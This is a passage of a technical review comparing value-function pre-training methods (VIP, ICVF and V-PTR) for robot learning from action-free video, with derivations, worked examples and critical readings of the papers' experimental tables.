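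The training video does not explain VIP's lead. MoCo and a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, also did far worse after training on Ego4D, although the autoencoder improved with more search. Learning a value function explains some of the lead. Ma and colleagues trained another encoder on the same video with the same distance, but used a plain squared temporal-difference error as the loss. It beat every encoder except VIP from the easy start but fell far behind from the hard start. They attribute VIP's advantage to the term that pulls the first and last frames together. They may be right, but the comparison also replaces the exponential with a square, so it can't show which change mattered.

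In the second test, an agent learned a policy by online reinforcement learning, with each encoder supplying both the policy's input and its reward. VIP reached about 40% success overall. This score is the highest success rate reached so far in training, so it can't fall if the policy later gets worse.

For tasks with a specified reward, the most informative run is a control in which Ma and colleagues kept VIP's features as the input but replaced the distance with the task's true sparse reward, given only on success. This agent solved no tasks. An agent that saw the exact state of the simulator made no progress with the sparse reward either, so VIP's features did not cause the failure. An agent that never succeeds by chance receives no reward to learn from, whatever its input. The gain in the kitchen therefore came from using the distance as a reward. The kitchen experiments do not test whether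 VIP's features also make a given reward easier to optimise, which would require combining them with a dense, hand-written reward.

The imitation results fit this reading. When policies copied demonstrated actions on 12 tasks from three simulators, VIP's features gave a success rate of 53.6%, compared with 55.9% for R3M, 51.2% for R3M without its language training, and 51.5% for the squared-error encoder. VIP is about as good an input to a policy as other encoders trained on the same video, and its advantage appears only when the distance between features is itself used.

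Results outside VIP also show that an encoder can provide good inputs to a policy but poor rewards. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, compared 14 frozen encoders on 21 simulated manipulation tasks. R3M was the best encoder for copying actions but the second worst as a source of reward, with a success rate of 25%. The reward matched the agent's whole trajectory to a demonstration instead of using a single goal image, and MoCo, which was not trained on video, was among the better encoders for it. This is probably because a full demonstration always has some frame close to the agent's current one, so the distance only has to be accurate over short ranges, whereas VIP's reward has to be accurate from the start of the task to the end.

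Results from a small number of seeds can also vary widely. When Hu and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning runs on one set of tasks with six new seeds, R3M's success rate changed by about 25 percentage points. Ma and colleagues used three seeds, but they averaged over 36 combinations of task and camera, which should make their overall figure steadier than the result for any one task.

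### Four tasks on a real robot

For the real arm, Ma and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations per task, except for closing a drawer, where they used 10 demonstrations and 20 failed attempts. They then trained policies offline, using either plain copying, which treats every recorded action alike, or reward-weighted regression. The second method also copies the recorded actions, but weights each one by exp(τR), where τ is a constant, so that actions followed by more progress count more. They tested each policy 10 times, varying the object's position. The table gives the percentage of successes.

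| Task | VIP, weighted by reward | VIP, plain copying | R3M, weighted by reward | R3M, plain copying | No pre-training, plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 100 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| Push bottle | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Place toy melon on plate | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold towel | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap of nine successes to none on the towel is too large to be due to chance, even with only ten attempts, but the gap of nine to seven on the bottle could be. The first two columns give the cleanest comparison in the table because the features and demonstrations are identical and only the weights differ. Weighting by VIP's reward raised the towel result from 2 successes to 9 and the melon result from 1 to 6. Ma and colleagues saw policies weighted by VIP's reward try again after a failed first grasp, which the policies weighted by R3M's reward did not do.

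The table's error bars show the spread over ten attempts, so they don't measure how much retraining the policy would change the result. R3M did worse at plain imitation here than in the R3M paper's robot tests, which Ma and colleagues attribute to different equipment and a single fixed camera. VIP's results were weak under another group's protocol.

VIP also needs a lot of video. When encoders were trained with the same loss on only the demonstrations for a task, the robot failed every attempt, and its safety system stopped nearly all of its movements.

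### Where the derivation and the data part ways

VIP always takes the goal from the same clip as the frames before it, and its loss assumes that the person was heading there. A random stretch of Ego4D often ends at a frame the person wasn't trying to reach. The loss still treats every step as one step closer to the goal, even when the person paused or walked the wrong way. What VIP learns is therefore closer to the recorded time gap than the term "optimal value function" implies. VIP also has little chance to stitch recordings together, because the loss pulls a frame only towards goals from its own clip.

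If the distance mostly reflects recorded time, predicting that time directly might work as well. Liu and colleagues tested this on ten simulated manipulation tasks. Their method, TimeRewarder, takes two frames from one video and predicts the signed gap between them as a fraction of the video's length. As a reward, it beat VIP on all ten tasks, whichever of two network architectures VIP used. In one failed attempt, the arm made the motions of opening a window without touching the handle, and VIP rewarded it because the images looked right. The comparison tests VIP's loss rather than the encoder trained on human video, since both methods learned from 100 demonstrations of each task. It also suited TimeRewarder, because a scripted controller produced the demonstrations, so the recorded gaps were probably close to the shortest possible ones, unlike those in home video.

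In the dual, V minimises the expression while the features maximise it. To get the final loss, Ma and colleagues assume that the best V has already been found, then replace it with −D. The same weights now play both roles, and training pushes them in the direction meant for the features. As a result, the soft maximum favours the opposite side, a change that the derivation leaves out.

Suppose that after some frame, half the recordings reach the goal at once and the other half continue to a frame at distance 10. The fast route implies a distance of 1 for the first frame, and the slow route implies 10.8. The pair on the slow route weighs about 18,000 times as much in the loss as the pair on the fast one, whatever the first frame's current distance, so training mainly raises that distance to fit the slow route. Expectile regression with τ above one half gives more weight to the fast route. Ma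 and colleagues suggest that VIP, unlike the squared-error loss, can learn values better than those of the recorded behaviour. The dual has that property, but the loss they trained probably does not.

The same arithmetic applies when chance, rather than choice, determines the next frame. The proof rules this out by assuming deterministic dynamics, which allows it to replace the expected value of the next frame with the value of the observed one. In real video, a dropped cup or another person walking in can determine what follows, and the final loss then gives most weight to the unlucky outcomes.

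VIP's distance is also the same in both directions, although temporal distance may not be. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and report no harm in practice. Their tests would not easily have revealed any, because each one used only distances to a single goal, and doors and drawers are about as easy to open as to close.

Finally, the user has to express the task as an image. That excludes tasks that depend on the order of steps, and it causes problems when the same view occurs twice. Liu and colleagues describe a hand that reaches for a drawer and later withdraws past the same spot. The two images are identical, but one is four steps from the end and the other is one. Any distance computed from a single frame must be the same for both, for instance the average of 2.5, so the reward is wrong both times.

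## ICVF: predicting outcomes under many intentions

VIP learns how far each frame is from the end of its clip, so it models only what the person in the video went on to do. An intention-conditioned value function (ICVF) also models what would happen if the agent pursued a different aim. Ghosh and colleagues designed it for pre-training on action-free recordings. They argue that, with perfect training, its features can represent the optimal value function of any reward.

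### A state, an outcome and an intention

An intention z is a task with its own reward function r_z, and acting with intention z means following the best policy for that reward. The ICVF measures how much the agent will see of an outcome state s+ if it starts from s and acts with intention z:

V(s, s+, z) = E[ Σ γ^t · 1(s_t = s+) ]

The term 1(s_t = s+) is 1 if the agent is at s+ at step t and 0 otherwise, so V is the expected number of steps spent at s+, with later steps discounted. Multiplying V by 1−γ gives the probability of finding the agent at s+ after a random delay. The contrastive critic estimates this probability for the data-collecting policy, while the ICVF gives a separate value for each intention.

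In a corridor of four cells, A to D, with γ = 0.9, an agent starts in A and intends to reach D and stay there. The ICVF is 1 for outcome A, 0.9 for B, 0.81 for C and 0.729/(1−0.9) = 7.29 for D. If the agent instead intends to stay in A, the ICVF is 10 for outcome A and 0 for the other cells. A goal-conditioned value function contains only the entries where the outcome is also the goal, such as the 7.29. The ICVF's remaining entries describe what the agent passes on its way.

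Those entries are what make the function useful for other rewards. The value of any reward r under intention z is a weighted sum of outcomes:

V_r^z(s) = Σ r(s+) · V(s, s+, z)

If each step in B gives a reward of 5 and each step in D gives a reward of 1, walking to D has a value of 5 × 0.9 + 7.29 = 11.79. Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, call the same function a state-successor measure. They avoid the name ICVF because the function is a value in the usual sense only when the reward is at s+ alone.

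### Why the features make values linear

A network that took s, s+ and z together could learn this function without producing any φ(s) to pass on to a later task. Ghosh and colleagues therefore give the network a fixed structure. With n states and one fixed intention, the ICVF is an n × n table with a row for each starting state and a column for each outcome:

M_z = I + γP_z + γ²P_z² + … = (I − γP_z)⁻¹

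Here P_z holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under intention z, and I is the identity matrix. To read one entry, multiply the table from the left by a vector that selects s and from the right by a vector that selects s+. The learned version keeps this form but replaces the n-dimensional vectors with shorter ones:

V(s, s+, z) ≈ φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s+)

Both φ(s) and ψ(s+) are vectors of d numbers, and T(z) is a d × d matrix that encodes the agent's behaviour. The later task uses only φ.

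If the factorisation is exact, the claim about rewards takes three lines to prove:

V_r^z(s) = Σ r(s+) · V(s, s+, z)

= Σ r(s+) · φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s+)

= φ(s)ᵀ [ T(z) · Σ r(s+) ψ(s+) ]

All three sums run over the outcomes s+. The bracket does not depend on s, so it is a single vector of weights, and the value is linear in φ(s).

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a version that allows for error. If the squared errors of the factorisation over all pairs of s and s+ sum to at most ε, then some weight vector approximates V_r^z with a total squared error of at most ε · Σ r(s+)². The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum above. Since Σ r² is 1 for a reward of 1 at a single goal state and 1,000 for the same reward at a thousand states, the bound is tightest for goal-like rewards and loosens as the reward spreads over more states.

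The sum Σ r(s+) ψ(s+) from the proof turns any reward function into a vector of d numbers. For the task of reaching a state g, that vector is ψ(g), so the network can take ψ(g) as its input z. The same ψ then describes both outcomes and intentions.

### Judging a step without its action

The ICVF satisfies a Bellman equation, meaning that its value at one state follows from its values one step later:

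V(s, s+, z) = 1(s = s+) + γ · E[ V(s′, s+, z) ]

The next state s′ has to come from the best action for z, which is the action that maximises r_z(s) + γE[V(s′,z,z)]. Recordings without actions don't show which action that was. They do show where the step led, so Ghosh and colleagues judge the step by its result:

A = r_z(s) + γV(s′,z,z) − V(s,z,z)

This estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the step from s to s′ was for intention z than the agent currently expects. If the step brought the agent closer to the goal than expected, A is positive, and training treats the step as one that an agent with that goal might have taken.

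Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a recorded pair (s, s′), and draw an outcome s+ and a goal for z from anywhere in the dataset.
2. Compute A from the network's current estimates.
3. Set the weight w to 0.9 if A is positive or zero and to 0.1 if it is negative.
4. Adjust φ, T and ψ to reduce w · ( V(s,s+,z) − 1(s = s+) − γV̄(s′,s+,z) )², where V̄ is a copy of the network that changes slowly to keep the targets stable.

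ICVF's training objective is a variant of the expectile regression used by Kostrikov and colleagues. In the ordinary version, the weight depends on the sign of the error, which pushes every estimate upwards. In ICVF, the weight depends on whether the step suited the intention, and the same weight applies to every outcome. Estimates go up for outcomes that the agent would meet on its way to the goal and down for those it would avoid.

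Suppose half the recordings that pass a junction enter a room on the left, half enter one on the right, and all of them stay in the room they enter. With the left room as the goal and γ = 0.9, the true ICVF at the junction is 9 for the left room and 0 for the right. Training gives steps to the left nine times the weight of steps to the right, so the estimates settle at 8.1 and 0.9, as if an agent heading for the left room took the wrong turn one time in ten. Averaging over the data with equal weights, as a contrastive critic does, would give 4.5 for both rooms, whatever the goal.

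Because the outcome and the goal can come from different recordings, ICVF can also stitch recordings together, which VIP's loss is unlikely to do. The drawback is that each estimate depends on other estimates through both the target and the weight.

### Which rewards the guarantee covers

An exact factorisation would make the claim about all rewards true, but so would an untrained vector that gives each state its own coordinate. The table M_z is invertible, so its rank is n, and a product of smaller matrices can equal it only if d is at least n. An exact factorisation therefore gives φ enough independent dimensions to make every function of the state linear in φ, including the optimal value of any reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove the corresponding result for forward-backward representations, a related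 method that uses actions. There the number of features must be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is infinite for a robot with continuous movements.

Useful features are much smaller than that, so the error ε matters, and it may not be small. In *Shift Before You Learn*, Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2025) point out that tables like M_z are not even approximately low-rank. The first term of the series shows why. It is the identity matrix, because an agent always sees the state it starts in, and for 1,000 states the best approximation of that matrix with 256 dimensions leaves a squared error of 744. Dubail and colleagues show that the table compresses much better without the first few steps. A network with few features should therefore learn the long-range layout of an environment more accurately than its local detail.

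The second limit is the set of intentions. The error bound holds for policies in the trained set, and Ghosh and colleagues train only on intentions to reach states in the dataset. Stojanovic and Proutiere observe that this effectively reduces the method to goal-conditioned learning. The best policy for a general reward may not be the quickest way to reach any particular state.

For example, a robot might be able to reach its charger in two steps through a puddle or in four steps around it. The reward is 1 for every step at the charger and −10 for every step in the puddle. At γ = 0.9, the detour has a return of 0.9⁴/(1−0.9) = 6.56. The goal-reaching policy for the charger goes through the puddle, and its return is −9 + 8.1 = −0.9. Policies that aim for any other state have a return of at most 0 from the start, so the best policy for this reward is outside the trained set. The proposition guarantees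 good features for the policy that goes through the puddle but does not cover the one that takes the detour.

Chaining goals narrows this gap. The robot can first aim for the halfway point of the detour and then for the charger. Stojanovic and Proutiere prove a formula for the value of such a plan. If the agent heads for a waypoint w and then switches to a policy π, the value from s is

V_r^w(s) + [ V(s,w,w) / V(w,w,w) ] · ( V_r^π(w) − V_r^w(w) )

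For the robot this is 0 + 0.81 × (8.1 − 0) = 6.56, the value of the detour. Only V_r^w(s) and V(s,w,w) depend on s, and with an exact factorisation both are linear in φ(s), so the value of any plan with a fixed waypoint is also linear in φ(s). This result does not extend to the optimal value function as a whole, because different starting states need different waypoints, and each waypoint has its own weights.

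Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, prove a similar error bound for a method that trains policies along with the features. They also state that getting an optimal policy for every reward requires an exact factorisation and trained policies that are optimal for all rewards linear in the outcome features. Policies trained only to reach goals do not meet the second condition.

### When luck looks like skill

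Because A depends on a single recorded next state, it overestimates values when outcomes are partly random, which is the usual weakness of expectile regression without actions. *HIQL* (2023) explains that the estimates come out as if the agent could control all the randomness.

The two rooms show how this affects the ICVF. Suppose the agent has no choice at the junction and a faulty door sends it left 10% of the time and right 90% of the time. The true values are 0.9 for the left room and 8.1 for the right, whatever the agent's goal. With the left room as the goal, the 10% of steps that go left get a weight of 0.9 and the rest get 0.1, so the two groups count equally and both estimates are 4.5. With the right room as the goal, the estimates are 0.1 for the left room and 8.9 for the right. The estimates change with the intention, although the intention has no effect on where the agent goes.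 If a later task gives a reward of −1 for each step in the right room, the model would predict a loss of 4.5 for an agent that aims left, when the true expected loss is 8.1.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) gives an example from the game Connect Four. A player can try to win quickly by stacking four pieces in the rightmost column, but this works only if the opponent fails to block. The few recorded games where it worked make it look like an excellent plan.

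Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this optimism bias and say it was not a major problem in their experiments. The simulated ant follows deterministic physics, though, so the maze results could hardly have revealed it. They also describe the estimate as unbiased under exogenous noise. That seems right only if the noise doesn't affect whether the agent has reached its goal. But in their setup a goal is a whole recorded state or image, including anything moving in the background.

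*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses the same action-free estimate for an ordinary goal-conditioned value and reports that it performs well in practice. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the bias as a limitation. Its methods use an action-free value only for high-level planning, and in an ant maze with random teleporters they trailed implicit Q-learning by less than a version of HIQL did. This suggests that the bias hurts performance when outcomes depend on chance. Both that paper and HIQL propose separating the parts of the state that the agent controls from the rest, but neither does it.

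### The ant mazes

In the main experiment, a simulated four-legged ant has to walk to the top-right corner of a maze. Its state has 29 numbers, mostly joint angles and velocities. Ghosh and colleagues pre-trained on a million frames without actions or rewards, then trained an implicit Q-learning agent on 250,000 labelled transitions (about 250 trajectories). They used two mazes, each with a "diverse" and a "play" dataset, and ran each setting five times.

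The comparison included a contrastive method and CURL, which matches two altered copies of the same state. It also included RLV, which trains a model on the labelled transitions to predict the action between two states, uses that model to label the passive data, and trains the agent on all the data. RLV does not learn features from the passive data. The oracle received the true actions and rewards for all one million frames. The numbers are success rates.

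| Maze and dataset | No pre-training | CURL | Contrastive | RLV | ICVF | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, diverse | 0.45 ± 0.05 | 0.44 ± 0.30 | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.46 ± 0.25 | 0.66 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
| Medium, play | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.22 ± 0.28 | 0.42 ± 0.05 | 0.75 ± 0.05 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.75 ± 0.06 |
| Large, diverse | 0.18 ± 0.11 | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.33 ± 0.03 | 0.32 ± 0.11 | 0.42 ± 0.07 |
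| Large, play | 0.26 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 0.29 ± 0.02 | 0.35 ± 0.07 | 0.35 ± 0.02 | 0.41 ± 0.03 |

ICVF beat the agent without pre-training in all four settings and came close to the oracle in the medium maze. In Ghosh and colleagues' table, ICVF ties with RLV on both "play" datasets and is 0.01 behind on the large "diverse" one. It is clearly ahead only on the medium "diverse" dataset, where RLV's runs varied a lot. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that ICVF had the highest final performance in all four settings. Ghosh and colleagues do note that this is the ideal case for RLV, because the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same ant in the same maze. These results give little reason to prefer ICVF when such data is available.

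Five runs are also few for a method whose results can vary widely. Stojanovic and Proutiere later included ICVF in a goal-reaching comparison on a newer set of ant mazes. It succeeded 46% of the time in the medium maze, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points over five seeds. Its success rate was 28 ± 3% in the large maze and zero in the giant maze.

These results are harder to connect with the theory because of how the agent uses the features. The pre-trained weights go only into the value network V(s), while the critic Q and the policy start from scratch. The proposition is about frozen features with a linear model on top, but in early experiments freezing the features often made the value estimates diverge. This is consistent with the proposition, since temporal-difference learning can fail to find a good linear solution even when one exists. Ghosh and colleagues therefore kept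 training the features and added the pre-training loss, still computed on the passive data, with a weight of 100. The contrastive method and CURL used a weight of 1, chosen in the same coarse search. The gain thus comes from the pre-trained initialization combined with continued training on the million frames.

The task is also a favorable case for the guarantee, because its reward is for reaching a place, so the best policy is close to the goal-reaching intentions that ICVF trains on. The maze results show that the features help with a distant goal, but they don't test the gap in the proposition.

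### What the features contain

For a more direct test, Ghosh and colleagues froze the features and fitted linear value functions for ten random goals in the maze. ICVF had an average error of 11.9, compared with 12.9 for CURL and the contrastive method and 13.8 for VIP. These differences are about as large as the reported spread of roughly 1. The direction in which the value increases matters more to an agent than its exact size, and ICVF's estimate pointed broadly the right way 74% of the time, against 70% for VIP, 64% for CURL and 63% for the contrastive method. The test used SARSA, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of the data-collecting policy, and compared the result with the optimal value, so some of the error comes from the data and not from the features. This may be why the four methods are so close.

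Another network reconstructed the ant's state from its features, with a relative error of 2% for position in the maze, 15% for joint angles and 40% for joint velocities. One would expect this pattern from a compressed successor measure, which preserves the layout but blurs local detail. The features suit navigation, but a reward for running fast or keeping the body level would depend on the information they lose, so a frozen encoder would probably work badly for it.

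Larger mazes also need more features. With d = 4, 32, 256 and 2,048, the success rate on the medium "diverse" dataset was 0.48, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.68. On the large one, it was 0.02, 0.20, 0.32 and 0.30. The rate with four features on the large dataset was much lower than the 0.18 achieved without pre-training.

Ghosh and colleagues also removed the two main ideas one at a time. When they modelled only one intention, the behaviour of the data-collecting policy, results got worse in the large mazes but not in the medium ones. They suspect that long routes are harder to capture without modelling purposeful behaviour. This is plausible because an average over wandering trajectories is less informative about the best route as the distance grows.

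More surprisingly, replacing the factorisation with an unrestricted network over φ(s), the outcome and the intention improved the approximation of the ICVF but made the features worse for control. An unrestricted network can do the difficult part of the computation after φ(s), so φ(s) may contain the relevant information only in a form that is hard to extract. The factorised model can only combine the features linearly, so the encoder has to do the difficult part. A lower pre-training error is therefore not a reliable sign of better features, and the benefit of ICVF comes partly from the network's architecture, not just from the quantity it predicts.

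### Other bodies and YouTube videos

The XMagical benchmark tests whether the features transfer to a different body. An agent, seen from above, has to push three blocks into a goal zone, with partial reward for each block. The agent can be a gripper or one of three sticks of different lengths, and each moves differently. For each form, Ghosh and colleagues combined about 50,000 frames of optimal behaviour with 100,000 frames from an imitation of it. Pre-training used video of either the gripper or the three sticks. The final agent was always the gripper, with only 10,000 labelled transitions to learn from.

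VIP and the contrastive method learned useful features from videos of the gripper, but only ICVF performed well after pre-training on videos of the sticks. RLV did decently with gripper videos but failed completely with stick videos, since a model of how the gripper moves can't label the movements of a stick. Some competing encoders occasionally failed to track the agent's position. Ghosh and colleagues published these results as learning curves, which show the order of the methods more clearly than the size of the gaps between them.

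This is a better argument for ICVF than the mazes because it covers a case where guessing the missing actions doesn't work. But only the body changes, while the camera, blocks and task stay the same, and the sticks in the videos already do what the gripper has to learn. A human kitchen video differs from a robot's view in many more ways.

The last experiment used about 90 minutes of YouTube video for each of four Atari games: Pong, Breakout, Seaquest and Q*bert. Ghosh and colleagues cropped the videos, converted them to small greyscale images and adjusted the frame rate to roughly match the simulator. They left out videos with major changes to the rules, but the rest still had odd colours and text overlays, and one was filmed by pointing a phone at a screen. Randomly cropping the images and changing their brightness and contrast helped every method. The agent then trained offline on 100,000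 labelled frames, about half an hour of play.

ICVF features gave much higher scores than the other methods in three of the four games. A method that predicts the next state came second. In a linear probe, ICVF features were also better at predicting the actions of an expert agent that had trained on 100 times more data. Much like the features in the maze, the learned values had the right overall structure but were not smooth from one frame to the next.

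The Atari results matter most for the claim about rewards, because maximizing a game score is different from reaching a single state. A Breakout player earns points for every brick, so the best policy need not be the fastest route to any particular screen. The features helped in most of the games even though the training intentions were all goals. However, the encoder kept learning from the labelled frames during fine-tuning, which may have made up for whatever the features lacked. The experiment therefore supports using ICVF to initialize the encoder for a reward-specified task, but it does not show that the frozen features could represent the value of the score.

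## V-PTR: value pre-training tested on a real robot

Ghosh and colleagues tested ICVF on simulated agents and Atari games. In *Robotic Offline RL from Internet Videos via Value-Function Pre-Training*, Bhateja, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested it on a real robot arm, using a system called V-PTR (Video Pre-Training for Robots). The paper also gives the most direct comparison of ICVF with VIP, because it uses each to set the starting weights for the same offline reinforcement learning algorithm.

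### From human video to a robot task

V-PTR trains in three phases, each on less data that is closer to the final task.

The first phase trains an ICVF on about four million pairs of consecutive frames from Ego4D, the human video dataset also used to train R3M and VIP. Random crops and colour changes keep the network from relying on accidental similarities between neighbouring frames. The next phase keeps only the image encoder.

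The second phase uses part of the Bridge dataset, which contains 150,000 recorded steps of a WidowX robot arm working in toy kitchens. These recordings include actions, rewards and a label for each task. Ego4D shows the world from a person's head, while the robot's camera looks over its shoulder, so the encoder has to adapt to a new view as well as a new body. Training uses conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a penalty for high Q-values on actions that are absent from the data. Without the penalty, the policy would favour untried actions whose values the network happens to overestimate. The loss for the Q-function is

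α · penalty + ( Q(s,a,t) − r − γQ̄(s′,a′,t) )²

where t is the task label, a′ is the best of four actions sampled from the policy, and Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the network. The Q-function and the policy each start with their own copy of the video-trained encoder, and both copies keep learning.

The third phase adds demonstrations of the target task under a new label and continues the same training. One tenth of each batch comes from the new task and the rest from the Bridge data, which limits overfitting. The reward is 1 on the last three steps of a demonstration and 0 before that. Bhateja and colleagues give 10 demonstrations per target task in their main text, but in their appendices they state that the main results used 44 and report the trials with 10 separately.

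### The trials

The main tasks were taking a croissant out of a bowl, putting a sweet potato on a plate, putting a knife in a pot, and putting a cucumber in a pot. The kitchen was new to the robot until the third phase. Each policy had 12 attempts per task, three from each of four gripper positions. In two of every three attempts, the object was slightly off to the side, so the robot couldn't succeed by closing the gripper where it started.

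Bhateja and colleagues repeated these trials with unfamiliar distractor objects in the scene. They also replaced the croissant with objects the robot had never handled. The table gives the number of successes.

| Method | Varied positions (of 48) | With distractors (of 48) | New objects (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-PTR | 24 | 20 | 3 |
| V-PTR without robot pre-training | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| No video (PTR) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
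| VIP, then CQL | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| VIP with frozen encoder, then CQL | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MVP, then imitation | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| R3M, then imitation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MVP is a masked autoencoder, and PTR is the robot-only method that V-PTR extends.

V-PTR's lead in the first two columns is too large to be explained by luck in individual attempts, but the table doesn't show how much the results would change if the same method were trained again. V-PTR also needed both kinds of pre-training, since removing either one reduced its successes with varied positions by more than two thirds.

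The third column, which covers new objects, is much weaker evidence. V-PTR tied with VIP and with its own version without robot pre-training, at 3 of 9, but Bhateja and colleagues write that V-PTR succeeded 50% of the time. The table may be missing a row. It lists only three objects, while the protocol pairs each of the four gripper positions with a different new object, which would make 12 attempts. Three successes with a fourth object would bring V-PTR to 6 of 12. Either way, there are too few attempts to rank the methods.

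In the paper's table, adding distractors raised VIP's successes from 2 to 4, while V-PTR and MVP each lost one in six of theirs. These results contradict the paper's statement that distractors hurt every method and hurt V-PTR least. V-PTR did better than the other methods with distractors mainly because it already had more successes without them.

With only 10 demonstrations per task, V-PTR succeeded in 15 of 48 attempts at the four main tasks, compared with 1 for VIP and none for PTR. This is probably the most useful result for anyone with little robot data.

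### Harder tasks and language labels

Two other tasks involved opening a microwave, which takes two stages, and sweeping beans into a pile with a tool. V-PTR opened the microwave in 5 of 12 attempts, VIP in 2 and PTR in none. In the sweeping task, V-PTR succeeded 6 times, VIP 5 and PTR 2. V-PTR swept a larger area and usually began a second sweep, which VIP was too slow to do, but a difference of one success is too small to show that V-PTR is more reliable than VIP.

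Results on the same tasks show that scores from 12 attempts are noisy. With only 10 demonstrations, V-PTR's microwave score rose from 5 to 8 and PTR's from 0 to 4. On the beans, PTR rose from 2 to 5 while V-PTR fell from 6 to 2. Less data should not make a robot better at opening a microwave, so a gap of three or four successes on one task doesn't mean much.

Bhateja and colleagues also replaced the task labels with descriptions in words, which a pre-trained language model turned into vectors. With these descriptions, V-PTR succeeded in 44 of 72 attempts over all six tasks, PTR in 21, and plain imitation in 8. On the four main tasks, PTR improved from 5 to 17 successes in 48 attempts, and V-PTR from 24 to 27. Video pre-training still helped, but the better task descriptions removed much of the disadvantage of PTR, which uses only robot data.

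A simulated version measured generalisation with more attempts. V-PTR beat PTR in every condition except one with a new container. The published results are percentage improvements on a logarithmic scale, which makes the practical gain hard to judge. For example, going from one success in 20 to two would count as a 100% improvement.

### What the comparisons isolate

R3M and MVP had frozen encoders and learned the robot tasks by imitation, following the protocols of their original papers. V-PTR used offline reinforcement learning and kept training its encoder, so any of these differences could explain its lead over R3M and MVP. The comparison with PTR has fewer such differences and shows that adding human video helped.

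Only the comparison with VIP tests the pre-training objective, but the two networks also use different normalisation. VIP's network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's output using statistics of the current batch of images. Temporal-difference learning is often unstable with batch normalisation, so Bhateja and colleagues froze VIP's statistics. V-PTR's network uses group normalisation, which needs only the image being processed. VIP's frozen statistics come from human video and may not suit robot images, so part of its worse performance could come from the network rather than the objective. Training V-PTR's architecture with VIP's loss would settle this, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

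The V-PTR experiments also don't include a frozen encoder. The robot results show that ICVF training provides good initial weights, which is a weaker claim than ICVF's theoretical guarantee about values that are linear in fixed features.

### Fitting values and mapping attention

One diagnostic does use frozen features. Bhateja and colleagues fitted a value function on features from PTR, VIP and V-PTR, using an exactly solvable form of SARSA, and measured its error on held-out robot data. The error was lowest with V-PTR's features. PTR was not trained on human video, so its features must come from robot training. If the other two encoders were also trained on robot data before the test, it doesn't measure what passive video alone provides.

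The choice of reward also favours features that measure time. The paper's scaling turns the reward into −1 per step and 10 on each of the last three steps. In a successful demonstration, a frame that comes k steps before the first positive reward therefore has the value

−(1−γ^k)/(1−γ) + 10γ^k(1 + γ + γ²)

At γ = 0.9, the value is 11.9 for k = 5 and −5.5 for k = 20. It depends only on the number of steps left, which temporal-distance methods already predict. The rewards in V-PTR's tasks only mark the end of a successful attempt, so good results on them are little evidence of how V-PTR would do with rewards for moving gently or keeping a cup level.

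Bhateja and colleagues also plotted how the values learned in the second phase changed during successful attempts, when they should rise steadily. All three methods' values rose steadily on the training data. *Q Value Visualizations*, a page on the project's website, reports that V-PTR's values were smoother than those of PTR and VIP, which became jagged on held-out recordings and with new distractors.

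Attention maps suggest a reason for the difference in success. They were made with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. V-PTR's policy responded mainly to the gripper and the objects, while the policies from PTR and VIP also responded strongly to the background. A policy that ignores the background should cope better with clutter, but the paper shows these maps for only a few frames and doesn't test whether the difference in attention caused the difference in success.

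### Why VIP did so much better in its own tests

VIP succeeded in only 2 of 48 attempts, whereas Ma and colleagues reported success rates of 60–100% on a real robot. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two groups used VIP. Ma and colleagues used VIP's distance to weight the demonstrated actions, and most of their success came from this weighting rather than from the features alone. The main V-PTR trials used VIP only to initialize the encoder and did not use the distance.

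This can't be the whole explanation, because Bhateja and colleagues also tried the weighted version on their two harder tasks. It never opened the microwave, and it swept the beans in 2 of 12 attempts.

The tests also differed. Ma and colleagues used a seven-joint Franka arm and placed objects within the range covered by the demonstrations, and two of their tasks needed only a push. Bhateja and colleagues used a six-joint WidowX arm and deliberately started it from more varied states than the demonstrations contained. Their main tasks all required a grasp, and the weaker methods typically moved towards the right object but misjudged its position or closed the gripper too early. Neither group ran its method in the other's set-up, so the effects of the robot and the task can't be separated from those of the method.

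Using VIP's distance as a reward can make a policy worse, even on a Franka arm. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) started with policies that succeeded in 40–45% of attempts and let them practise for 100 episodes. With VIP's distance as the reward, average success over three runs fell to 23.3% for opening a microwave, 8.3% for folding a cloth and 21.7% for wiping a counter. It rose to 76.7%, 73.3% and 56.7% with their own reward, which compares the object's motion with the motion predicted by a model trained on human video.

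In one of the VIP runs, the robot moved its gripper straight to the gripper's position in the goal image without picking up the cloth. In another attempt, it missed the microwave's handle, made the pulling motion anyway and still received reward. Ma and colleagues' robot could not exploit such errors because their method only reweighted actions already in the demonstrations. A robot that practises with the reward can find and repeat behaviour that the distance scores too highly. More practice may help it recover. In simulation, with about 20 times as many steps, VIP's reward worked as well as a hand-written reward in one of Verghese and Atkeson's two tasks.

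### Later systems

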